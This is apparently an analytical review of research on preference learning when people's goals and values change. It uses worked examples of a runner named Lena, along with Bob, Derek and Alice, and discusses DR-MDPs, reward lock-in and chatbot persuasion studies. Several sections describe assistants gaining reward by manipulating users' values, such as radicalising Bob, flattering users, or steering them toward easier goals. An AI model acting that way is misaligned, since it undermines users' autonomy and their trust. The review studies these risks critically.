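Commitments can also fail to show up in pooled data. Suppose everyone starts with the two options on a par, and then half commit to the cello and half to the marathon. Each person now gives firm answers that they didn't give before, but the group's percentages stay at 50, 95 and 50. Researchers would have to ask the same people repeatedly to see that their answers had become consistent.

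If people settle hard choices by committing, their later comparisons are evidence of what they decided and weak evidence of what was better beforehand. Wang describes a person resolving a hard choice as starting with no preference and forming one through deliberation that changes them. Wang's example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French forces and looking after his mother. Wang thinks that if the student deliberated and joined up, he would have remade himself in a way that he wouldn't have by tossing a coin.

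A preference model could mislead the next person who faces the same choice. Suppose 70% of people torn between running and the cello commit to running. A model trained on the preferences they report afterward will score running higher, and an assistant that uses it may tell a newcomer that running is better. The 70% may contain some information about which hobby tends to suit people. But if the options are on a par for the newcomer, the assistant has presented other people's decisions as a fact about her values.

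Even when choices are hard, preference comparisons can show how much better the cello would have to be before nearly everyone chose it. A learner can use this to estimate how wide the range of hard choices is. Wang therefore goes a little too far in saying that preference data can't reveal people's values when choices are hard because there is no preference to reveal.

Such a range could be represented by an ensemble, which Wang suggests building from reward models that weigh the same considerations slightly differently. The system treats an option as preferred if all the models rank it highest, and treats the choice as hard if they disagree. An ensemble whose weights on the physical side of life ran from 0.4 to 0.6 would describe Lena's position in January quite well. Her commitment could then remove the models that rank the cello highest. However, learning that running had been better all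 along would remove the same models, so the ensemble would need a separate record of why they were removed. Wang offers the idea as a conceptual exploration and hasn't tested it.

### Representing where a preference came from

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. It finds that 79% neither defined nor described values, and 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them. It classes 53% as treating values as static, but two readers of the same paper agreed on this only about half the time. The 82% figure partly reflects the selection of papers, all of which cite at least one of four influential works, mostly on learning from human feedback.

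The review recommends drawing on anthropology and psychology, and treating values as something people form in particular social settings. It offers no formal model, so it can't represent a value that someone holds because they chose it. Its checklist covers whether a paper allows values to change, but not whether people can change them by choice.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a model with three stages. A person first evaluates the options by several standards, such as health or beauty. They then weigh those evaluations against each other where they can, which may leave some options unranked, and finally they decide. In January, Lena would see that running is good for her health and the cello is beautiful, fail to rank them, and have to decide anyway.

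This comes closer to representing chosen values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues include acts of will among people's reasons, citing Chang's work, and say that people can change their values voluntarily. But the three stages run only from evaluation to decision. To represent a commitment, the model would need to let Lena's decision affect how she weighs health against beauty the next time, and they don't specify how it would do this.

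de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that a learner can infer some values from others. People rarely have a chance to show that they don't want a scorpion in the bedroom, but anyone who knows that they value their health can work it out. Similarly, if Miriam values not having the flu and believes that a vaccine will help, she will probably value being vaccinated. An ordinary utility function can record that she values both, but not that she values one because of the other.

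In de Font-Reaulx's formula, the value of an outcome $o$ is

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_{i} \text{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

Here $r(o)$ is what the outcome $o$ is worth in itself, and each impact is how much $o$ changes the expected value of some other outcome $x_i$. Suppose finishing the marathon is worth 20 more to Lena than not finishing, and going to bed early would raise her chance of finishing from 60% to 70%. An early night is then worth 2 to her, even if she gets nothing else from it. If she gives up the race, a learner with this model can predict that she will stop caring about early nights, energy gels and the weather in October, without seeing any new choices about them.

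The formula therefore works very well for deriving what follows from a goal, but it can't represent someone adopting one. If finishing matters to Lena partly because she chose it, that value has to go into $r(o)$, along with the value of anything she has enjoyed since childhood. A learner could add a separate term for value that depends on a commitment, but estimating it would require evidence from before and after the commitment.

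The method in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) starts with a list of named values. It learns what each one means in practice, for instance from comparisons of which route is more sustainable, and then infers from a person's behaviour how much weight they give each value. The researchers tested it on simulated firefighters and on simulated drivers in a road network based on Shanghai's.

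The method recovered the firefighters' weights almost exactly. It had more trouble with the drivers, because fast roads also tend to save fuel. One simulated driver gave sustainability no weight, but the method gave it 0.15 and put too little on efficiency. It still correctly predicted 95% of that driver's preferences between routes. If Lena's runs always combine fresh air with company, a learner will have the same trouble telling which of them she values.

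In this framework, personal goals can affect a choice only when a person's values leave the options tied. That would fit Lena's choice in January if she valued the marathon and the cello exactly equally. But once the neighbour's offer makes the cello slightly better, the framework predicts that she will switch. So it rules out goal persistence by assumption. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues leave context-dependent weights for future work and acknowledge that their fixed datasets can't reflect changes in values.

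In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) call for "thick models of value", which limit what can count as a value. They object that preferences mix values with impulses, addictions and social pressure. If someone puts a career before relationships, a preference model represents the choice the same way whether the motive is ambition or social pressure. One of their examples of a thick model treats values as criteria people use in choosing, excluding those that are merely a means to something else.

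Edelman and colleagues also want to distinguish changes of value that people would endorse on reflection from drift or manipulation. One test they discuss is whether the new value corrects an error or omission in the old one. If Lena had neglected her health until a doctor warned her, her new interest in exercise would pass this test. But when she chose running over the cello, the two were on a par, so she could have chosen the cello just as reasonably, and her choice didn't correct anything. Nobody manipulated her either. The test therefore doesn't clearly classify a value that someone holds because they chose it, although a thick model could add a category for such values. Edelman and colleagues describe the whole approach as still mostly theoretical.

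### What adding context can fix

A much simpler response to the pooling problem is to include the goal in an ordinary preference model's input. If the input records whether a person is training for a marathon, the model can learn the correct gap for each group, which is 0 for people who aren't training and 2.2 for people who are.

*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) shows that preference models can be trained to take context into account. Its datasets include cases where a change of context reverses which of two responses is better. Existing models made some use of the context but did not always consider it fully. A fairly small model trained to use context did better than much larger ones, including GPT-4 Turbo.

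Simple models are also easier to fit and test. With only 20 comparisons from each period, the difference between 50% and 90% is about three times its standard error, so a developer would probably notice that pooling had hidden a difference between the periods. Estimating how Lena weighs health against beauty, and how her decisions alter those weights, would take far more data. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticize reward functions in general, but they accept that a single score can be adequate in narrow settings such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade one consideration against another.

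The ordinary model with added context is probably the better tool for predicting which plan people will choose this week, but it has more trouble with longer periods. Lena's goal and the date changed together, so the developer needs data from people who adopted goals at different times to separate the effect of having a goal from the effect of spring weather. Even with such data, the developer can't tell from 90% accuracy during training whether people are filtering, have a goal bonus or have changed their standing values. The model also treats the goal as a fact about the situation, like the weather, so it leaves out why Lena adopted the goal and whether she is glad to have it.

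Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that a system that adds up rewards across contexts, and can influence the context, has an incentive to move people into the contexts with the highest rewards. If rewards are generally higher for people training for a race, an assistant could increase its total reward by persuading users to enter races.

Comparisons can't even establish that the scores should be higher. Suppose $r(x,c)$ is the score of plan $x$ in context $c$. Adding the same amount $k(c)$ to every plan in that context leaves the differences unchanged:

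$$[r(1,c)+k(c)] - [r(2,c)+k(c)] = r(1,c) - r(2,c)$$

The model therefore makes the same predictions whether training for a marathon adds 5 to every score or takes 5 away. People compared plans within a context, and nobody compared having the goal with not having it. An assistant that maximised the total would encourage or discourage marathons based on a number the data did not determine.

### Asking people for their reasons

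Lena can supply some of what is missing by explaining her choices. Edelman and colleagues describe interviews, developed by Klingefjord and colleagues, in which a language model asks people what they pay attention to when they choose. One question was how a chatbot should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some people at first wanted it to quote the Bible against abortion, but on reflection said they would look for chances for her to talk to mentors with more life experience.

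The interviews exclude criteria that only serve some further end. If Lena said she looks for runs that get her outdoors and ready for October, getting outdoors would count as a value, but getting ready for October probably wouldn't. This separates standing values from an adopted goal fairly directly. A learner meant to help her in April should still keep both answers and label them differently.

The learner's estimate depends on how it uses Lena's reasons. Suppose that in April she chooses running over the cello in 18 of 20 comparisons, and that without the race she would have chosen it in 10, or 50%. If she correctly marks the eight changed answers as due to the race and the learner discards them, 10 choices of running and 2 of the cello remain, or 83% for running. To get back to 50%, the learner has to ask what she would have chosen without the race and count those eight answers for the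 cello.

A person may not know how her preferences will change. The human data in *HorizonBench* (2026) include people's ratings of their preferences before and after life events, along with their explanations of why their own forecasts were wrong. The dataset links 4,715 pairs of ratings to 953 events, so it could help researchers find out when people misjudge how they will change. However, about 87% of the participants worked in data annotation or AI training and may be unusually practised at describing their preferences. The main measure also ignores the direction of a change, so it doesn't distinguish coming to love running from losing interest in it.

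People's explanations of their past choices can also mislead. Choosing something seems to make people like it a little more, so in April, Lena may sincerely say she chose running for reasons that mattered little to her in January. A note she wrote in January would be better evidence of how she chose, though not of what she values now.

People can also pick up their answers from someone else. Edelman and colleagues warn that open-ended questions about values attract political slogans, and that after a long conversation it becomes hard to tell users' own views from a model's suggestions. If an assistant asks Lena whether she runs because she loves being outdoors, she may agree because it sounds nice. The assistant would do better to ask what she enjoyed about her last run, and to record which reasons it suggested before she mentioned them.

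Finally, people may have a motive to give inaccurate answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that when a model pools many people's preferences, individuals can gain by misreporting theirs to shift the result in their favour. Something similar could happen between Lena in April and Lena in November. She might falsely tell her assistant that she has no interest in the cello so that it stops mentioning the neighbour's offer until the race is over. The assistant should treat that as a request about what to bring up, not as evidence of how much she would enjoy the cello.

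## Which values an assistant should serve when goals change

If Lena tells her assistant in May to stop mentioning the cello, it can do as she asks and bring up the neighbour's offer again after the race. Other conflicts are harder because a person's values may really have changed between one request and the next, and the assistant may have helped to change them. Carroll and colleagues assume that the assistant already knows how the person would evaluate everything at every stage, so that they can focus on the choice between the person's values at different times.

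### When the assistant can change the person

Their model is the Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP. It adds to an ordinary MDP a set of cognitive states that the person could be in, each written $\theta$. A cognitive state includes anything that affects the person's evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each one has its own reward function, $R_\theta$. The actions are the assistant's, and the transition function

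$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

gives the probability of the person's next cognitive state as well as the next state of the world. The assistant's actions can therefore change what the person wants.

Each reward function also scores the assistant's actions while the person is in some other cognitive state. In April, for example, Lena can have a view about what the assistant should do in November, even if she will feel differently by then.

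In one example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or leave him alone, which returns him to normal.

| Whose values | Leave Bob alone | Show him conspiracy theories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bob as he normally is | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

A policy is a rule for what the assistant does in each situation. It is optimal with respect to $\theta$ if no other policy earns more expected reward when $R_\theta$ scores every step. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal with respect to every cognitive state the person could reach. Bob's case is ambiguous because his normal self wants the assistant never to show him conspiracy theories, while his other self wants it always to show them.

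### Current values and initial values

It seems reasonable to judge each moment by the values the person has at that moment, since that is who has to live through it. The assistant then maximises

$$\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

Over three steps, leaving Bob alone yields a total reward of 30. Showing him conspiracy theories yields −100 the first time, when he still hates them, and 100 each time after that, for a total of 100. So the assistant turns him into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues prove that this can happen quite generally. In simple cases where the assistant can permanently change a person, it will do so if the change raises the long-run average reward and the assistant plans far enough ahead.

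The same incentive could affect Alice, who asked her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. If its training rewards it for her future satisfaction, it may learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice could then end up eating badly and feeling fine about it, which would have horrified her at the start.

Planning fewer steps ahead removes some of these incentives. An assistant that looked only two steps ahead would leave Bob alone. But clickbait is rewarded immediately and loses the reader's trust later, so a system that looks one step ahead will choose it.

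The assistant could instead judge everything by the person's initial values, replacing $\theta_t$ with $\theta_0$ in the formula. This protects Bob if he was his normal self when the assistant learned his preferences. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist, the assistant will try to keep him one, and to win him back if he loses interest. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Learning his preferences again may not help, because if Bob is still a conspiracy theorist, he will express the same preferences.

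An assistant that serves a person's initial values can even change them into someone who hates the result. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his assistant could motivate him to. If the assistant serves his initial values, it should motivate him and keep encouraging him, although as a poet he will dislike the life and rate every step of it at −10.

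Lock-in can also happen gradually. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model people whose assistants keep a running estimate of their values. If $V$ is what a person values and $M$ is the assistant's estimate, then

$$M_{t+1} = M_t + \lambda\,(V_t - M_t),$$

where $\lambda$ is how quickly the assistant updates. Relying on the assistant pulls the person's values towards $M$ with strength $\alpha$, while experience pulls them with strength $w$ towards whatever values suit their circumstances. Suppose those circumstances change at a steady speed $v$. Leaving out social influence and random changes, the person's values end up trailing behind by

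$$\frac{v}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right).$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.02$, this gap is six times as large as it would be without the assistant. If the assistant updates ten times as fast, the gap is only 1.5 times as large as it would be without it. People in the model also use an assistant more when it matches their values closely, so they may go on trusting it while they and the assistant both fall behind. The model assumes that assistants pull people towards their old values, so it isn't evidence that real assistants do.

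### An easy goal and a hard one

Suppose Lena is choosing a running goal for next year. A hard goal, qualifying for the Boston Marathon, is worth 10 to her, and she would have a 30% chance of achieving it. An easy goal, finishing a short race every month, is worth only 2 by her present values, but achieving it will be worth 6 to her if she adopts it. She would have a 90% chance of achieving the easy goal.

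| Goal | Chance of success | Score by her values before adopting it | Score by her values once she has adopted it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard | 30% | 3 | 3 |
| Easy | 90% | 1.8 | 5.4 |

An assistant that scores success by Lena's values at the time will steer her to the easy goal, which scores 5.4 against 3 for the hard one. An assistant that scores everything by her initial values will leave her with the hard goal, which scores 3 against 1.8 for the easy one.

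The first assistant only needs to raise the easy goal's value above about 3.3, not to 6, and it could do that with some praise and a chart of her progress. The score is the same whether the extra value is a goal bonus or a change in her standing values.

Using initial values works better here because the assistant then gets no credit for making an easy goal feel important. But suppose Lena takes up the short races on her own, and after two years she loves them. By her present values, they are worth 5.4 and Boston is worth 3. An assistant still using her initial values would keep nagging her about Boston.

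### Eight objectives and their failures

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that an assistant could have when the person's values can change.

| Objective | How it scores what happens | Main problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time reward | By the person's values at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | By their values at the end | Ignores any earlier objection to being changed |
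| Initial reward | By their values at the start | Can lock values in, or lead to a life the person hates |
| Natural shifts reward | By the values they would have had without the assistant | Gives up on helping them improve their values beyond that, and still makes Derek a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | By current values, but the assistant may not alter how they develop | Often leaves nothing useful to do |
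| Myopic reward | By current values, one step ahead | Makes the assistant less capable, and still allows clickbait |
| Privileged reward | By one set of values that someone has picked as correct | Someone has to pick it |
| ParetoUD | Allows only what every version of the person finds at least as good as inaction | Often recommends inaction |

Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time come close to optimising real-time reward. Standard RLHF comes close to optimising final reward, because people judge a response after reading it, when it may already have flattered or persuaded them.

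ParetoUD (Pareto-efficient and unambiguously desirable) is the most cautious. It also requires that the assistant could not do better for one version of the person without doing worse for another. Under ParetoUD, the assistant would usually do nothing in conflicts like Bob's, Derek's and Alice's, but it could help Lena a fair amount with her running. If a better training plan raised her chance of qualifying for Boston from 30% to 40%, the hard goal's score would rise from 3 to 4 by either set of values. Steering her to the easy goal would fail the test because it lowers the score from 3 to 1.8 by her earlier values.

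Carroll and colleagues give a good reason to doubt that a ninth objective could get every case right. In one example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI personal trainer could nudge her to work out, which she doesn't want now, but once she has some energy she will wish it always did. Her example has the same numbers as Bob's, with nudges in place of conspiracy theories. Many people would want the assistant to nudge Diana but leave Bob alone, and no objective that depends only on those numbers can recommend both.

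The assistant therefore needs to know how a change came about. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about people whose moral preferences shift over time. If someone's later answers reflect more careful thought, a system should probably follow them, but it might reasonably ignore a change caused by paying less attention to the information. By that standard, Lena's new love of short races would deserve more weight if she discovered it by running them than if it came from her assistant's praise.

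### Past, present and future selves

People face a version of this problem without any assistant. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience personally transformative if it changes what a person values. Becoming a parent is a common example. Someone who doesn't much want a child may expect to love being a parent if they have one, and to remain content if they don't. Either choice could leave them glad they made it, so they can't decide between the choices just by expecting to be glad afterwards. Some experiences are also epistemically transformative, meaning people can't know what they are like until they have had them.

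In a 2021 Open for Debate blog post named after his book *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Richard Pettigrew suggests that a person whose values may change should choose as if on behalf of a group made up of their past, present and future selves. Future selves deserve some weight because they have to live with the decision. Past selves may deserve some too, if they made sacrifices that benefit the present self. The present self may count for a bit more, but Pettigrew leaves the exact weights open.

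In Lena's case, suppose her later self gets a weight of $w$ and her present self gets the rest. The easy goal then scores

$$0.9 \times [2(1-w) + 6w] = 1.8 + 3.6w,$$

which beats the hard goal's 3 when $w$ is more than a third. With equal weights it wins by 3.6 to 3.

Giving weight to past selves could also matter for Lena's marathon. She made sacrifices for the race by getting up early all winter, and on Pettigrew's view she might owe it to that earlier self to take her wishes seriously in April. This closely resembles honouring a sunk cost, although the reason is gratitude rather than any hope of getting the effort back.

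Pettigrew's proposal seems sensible for Lena but riskier for her assistant. The later self who values the easy goal at 6 will exist only if Lena adopts that goal. Lena can decide to become that person, but if the assistant counts that person's values as a reason to steer her towards the goal, it uses the result of its influence to justify the influence. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, notes that philosophers have discussed rational choice under changing values at length but have hardly considered what such changes mean for autonomy.

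### Serving the current goal

An assistant could help people with whatever goal they have now. This respects the decision they made and doesn't require a theory of their deeper values. It also spares them from defending the goal repeatedly.

There is some evidence that assistants can help people make progress on their goals. Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026), in *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, randomly assigned 517 employed adults to set three career goals with an AI coach, with a written questionnaire or with no support. Two weeks later, the 323 people in the final analysis rated their progress on a seven-point scale. The average was 3.45 with the coach, 3.34 with the questionnaire and 3.02 with no support. The difference between the coach and the questionnaire was not significant.

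Compared with the questionnaire, the coach mostly made people feel more accountable for their progress. But their goals were no more self-concordant, meaning that people were no more likely to be pursuing them for reasons of their own. An assistant may thus get someone to work harder on a goal without helping them find a better one. If feeling accountable is close to feeling guilty, it might also keep people going after they have stopped caring about the goal.

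The rule works badly when a goal has stopped serving its purpose. If Lena took up running for her health and now has an injured knee, an assistant that helps her train through the pain serves her current goal but not her health. The rule also doesn't settle what an assistant should do for Alice, who wants a burger today but has a standing request never to be given one.

### Serving the values behind it

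If someone preparing for a race has an injured knee, the assistant could consider why they want to race and suggest swimming instead. Similarly, Edelman and colleagues suggest that AI agents should make plans that meet near-term goals without eroding a person's wider values.

Responding to Carroll and colleagues, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that influence on people's preferences is unavoidable and often fine, so designers should limit it instead of trying to eliminate it. They separate preferences into four layers: immediate wants, practical goals, longer-term commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. In their example, a person works longer hours to support their family, but the work starts to damage family life. The person may then need to revise the goal of earning more so that it serves their commitment to the family again.

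To capture this, they let $D_{\text{coh}}$ measure how strongly the layers disagree about what to do, given the person's preferences $\theta_t$ and situation $s_t$, and require that

$$\sum_{t} \gamma^t D_{\text{coh}}(\theta_t, s_t) \le \varepsilon_{\text{coh}}.$$

The limit $\varepsilon_{\text{coh}}$ is the amount of inner conflict that the assistant may allow over time.

An assistant could meet this limit in the wrong way. It could reduce the overworked parent's conflict by persuading them to spend less time at the office or to care less about family. Kanwal and Tran add other constraints, including one on manipulation and one requiring that people endorse the course of events on reflection. But they assess endorsement by the person's preferences at the end, which the assistant may have shaped, so that constraint alone would not have protected Bob.

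A more ordinary difficulty is that values rarely determine a single goal. In January, Lena's values gave her equal reason to choose the marathon or the cello. An assistant that served only those values would have no reason to favour the marathon, and once the neighbour offered a free cello, it might try to persuade her to switch. Whether or not her commitment gave her a new reason to run, the choice was hers, and the assistant would be reopening it without her permission.

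The assistant may also be wrong about what Lena values. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who's in Charge?* that each person has to discover their own values, so an AI that substitutes its own judgements risks disempowering people even when this is meant to help. Their warning applies best to cases like the marathon and the cello. In the knee case, Lena has probably told the assistant that she runs for her health, so it would be odd for the assistant to say nothing.

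### Asking when they diverge

An assistant that raises the conflict with Lena neither obeys her blindly nor overrules her. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) defends this kind of approach. It contrasts rhetoric, which aims to convince people of something for a given purpose, with Socratic inquiry, which can change people's views while leaving those views their own.

An assistant's questions can still influence a person's answers. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 US adults to advise people facing real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when their partner would rather stay. Before giving advice on one dilemma, 150 of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The models had instructions to act as thinking partners and not to recommend anything or advocate any values. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written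 summary of the considerations.

People who had chatted with a chatbot gave more weight than the readers did to personal interests, mainly achievement and power, and less to their relations with others. The difference was 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, depending on the model. How much people liked or trusted the chatbot didn't predict how much their values shifted.

By the next task, which involved no chatbot, the difference had almost disappeared. This suggests that the conversations changed which values people focused on without changing their lasting values. But the next task also used a different dilemma, so we can't tell whether people would have returned to their old priorities on the first dilemma. A temporary shift can also have permanent effects, for example if someone resigns from a job during it.

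So if Lena's assistant asks whether she still wants to run, it should probably wait before acting on her answer. It could ask on Monday and check again on Thursday before cancelling her race entry. It should also ask only when there are signs of trouble, such as an injury or several weeks of missed runs.

### Avoiding influence over which goals people adopt

The calculation about the easy goal is the main argument for an assistant to show restraint before a person has chosen a goal. There is also good evidence that chatbots can influence people when they try to.

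In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people rate how immoral various actions were on a nine-point scale and then discuss them with chatbots. One chatbot argued for leniency when a person's rating was above the midpoint and for strictness when it was below. Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, ratings in the lenient condition fell from 7.5 to 7.0 right after the conversation and to 6.8 at the follow-up. In the strict condition, ratings from 26 people rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. Ratings of actions discussed with a neutral chatbot hardly changed.

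The researchers report that further analyses ruled out regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme ratings to be less extreme the second time. It could have explained some of the effect because the chatbot always pushed towards the middle. The sample is small, and changing a verdict on a few actions is much narrower than changing a value. Still, the effect lasted far longer than the one Rahman and colleagues found, perhaps because this chatbot argued for a position and the researchers asked about the same actions again.

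Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million real-world conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, looking for ones that could distort people's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Anthropic.

The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe risk, so a system that learns from ratings could learn to produce more such conversations.

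The actual harms they describe are false beliefs that people acted on and messages that people sent and regretted, with comments such as "it wasn't me". None of these is a confirmed case of someone's values changing, but that is only weak reassurance, because a transcript seldom shows what a person valued beforehand.

Influence may also grow as people come to rely on assistants. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites a study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compared a flattering AI with a neutral one in a three-week experiment with 1,364 people. People usually preferred to take personal questions to friends and family, but the flattering AI narrowed that preference by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale,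 mainly by making people feel understood and not by making them more certain.

Helping someone set a goal doesn't have to involve much persuasion. *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (Schimpf, Maier and colleagues, 2026) compared five chatbots in an experiment with 543 people. Step-by-step guidance and feedback made people's goals more specific and their plans better, but didn't make them more committed. Tailored suggestions had no effect on the main outcomes, but those measured how well people formulated their goals, so the suggestions may still have affected which goals they chose.

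An assistant can't follow a literal ban on influence. If Lena asks for ideas, it has to list one of them first, and the order can influence her choice. Refusing to suggest anything would also deprive people of goals they would be glad to have found. Diana, for example, might never get off the couch.

A more workable version would let the assistant suggest goals but give it no credit for value that adopting them creates. The assistant would compare Lena's two goals at 3 and 1.8, tell her that people often grow fond of goals like the easy one, and let her decide how much that matters. If she adopted the easy goal and came to love it, the assistant would then use her new values. This avoids the nagging about Boston but doesn't fully prevent drift, because a long series of suggestions, each acceptable by her values at the time, could lead her somewhere she would have rejected at the start.

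### What to do about Alice

For most requests, helping with the person's current goal is a good default. The values behind the goal are more useful for noticing when something has gone wrong than for deciding what to do about it. When those values conflict with the goal, the assistant should usually ask the person.

The case of Alice's burger is harder because she anticipated the conflict and gave instructions about it. Her first request works like a resolution, which she made to guard against cravings. The assistant therefore has good reason to remind her of it before doing anything else. The case would be different if her doctor told her she could eat what she likes, because that would remove the reason for the resolution.

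If Alice has no such news and still wants the burger, a flat refusal is hard to defend, because she is an adult and can order it from another app in a minute. But helping at once would make her first request pointless, and she may have chosen this assistant because it promised to be firm. The assistant could have avoided much of the difficulty by asking at the start how firm she wanted it to be. She might have chosen an hour's delay before any fast-food order, which would outlast many cravings and still leave the decision to her.
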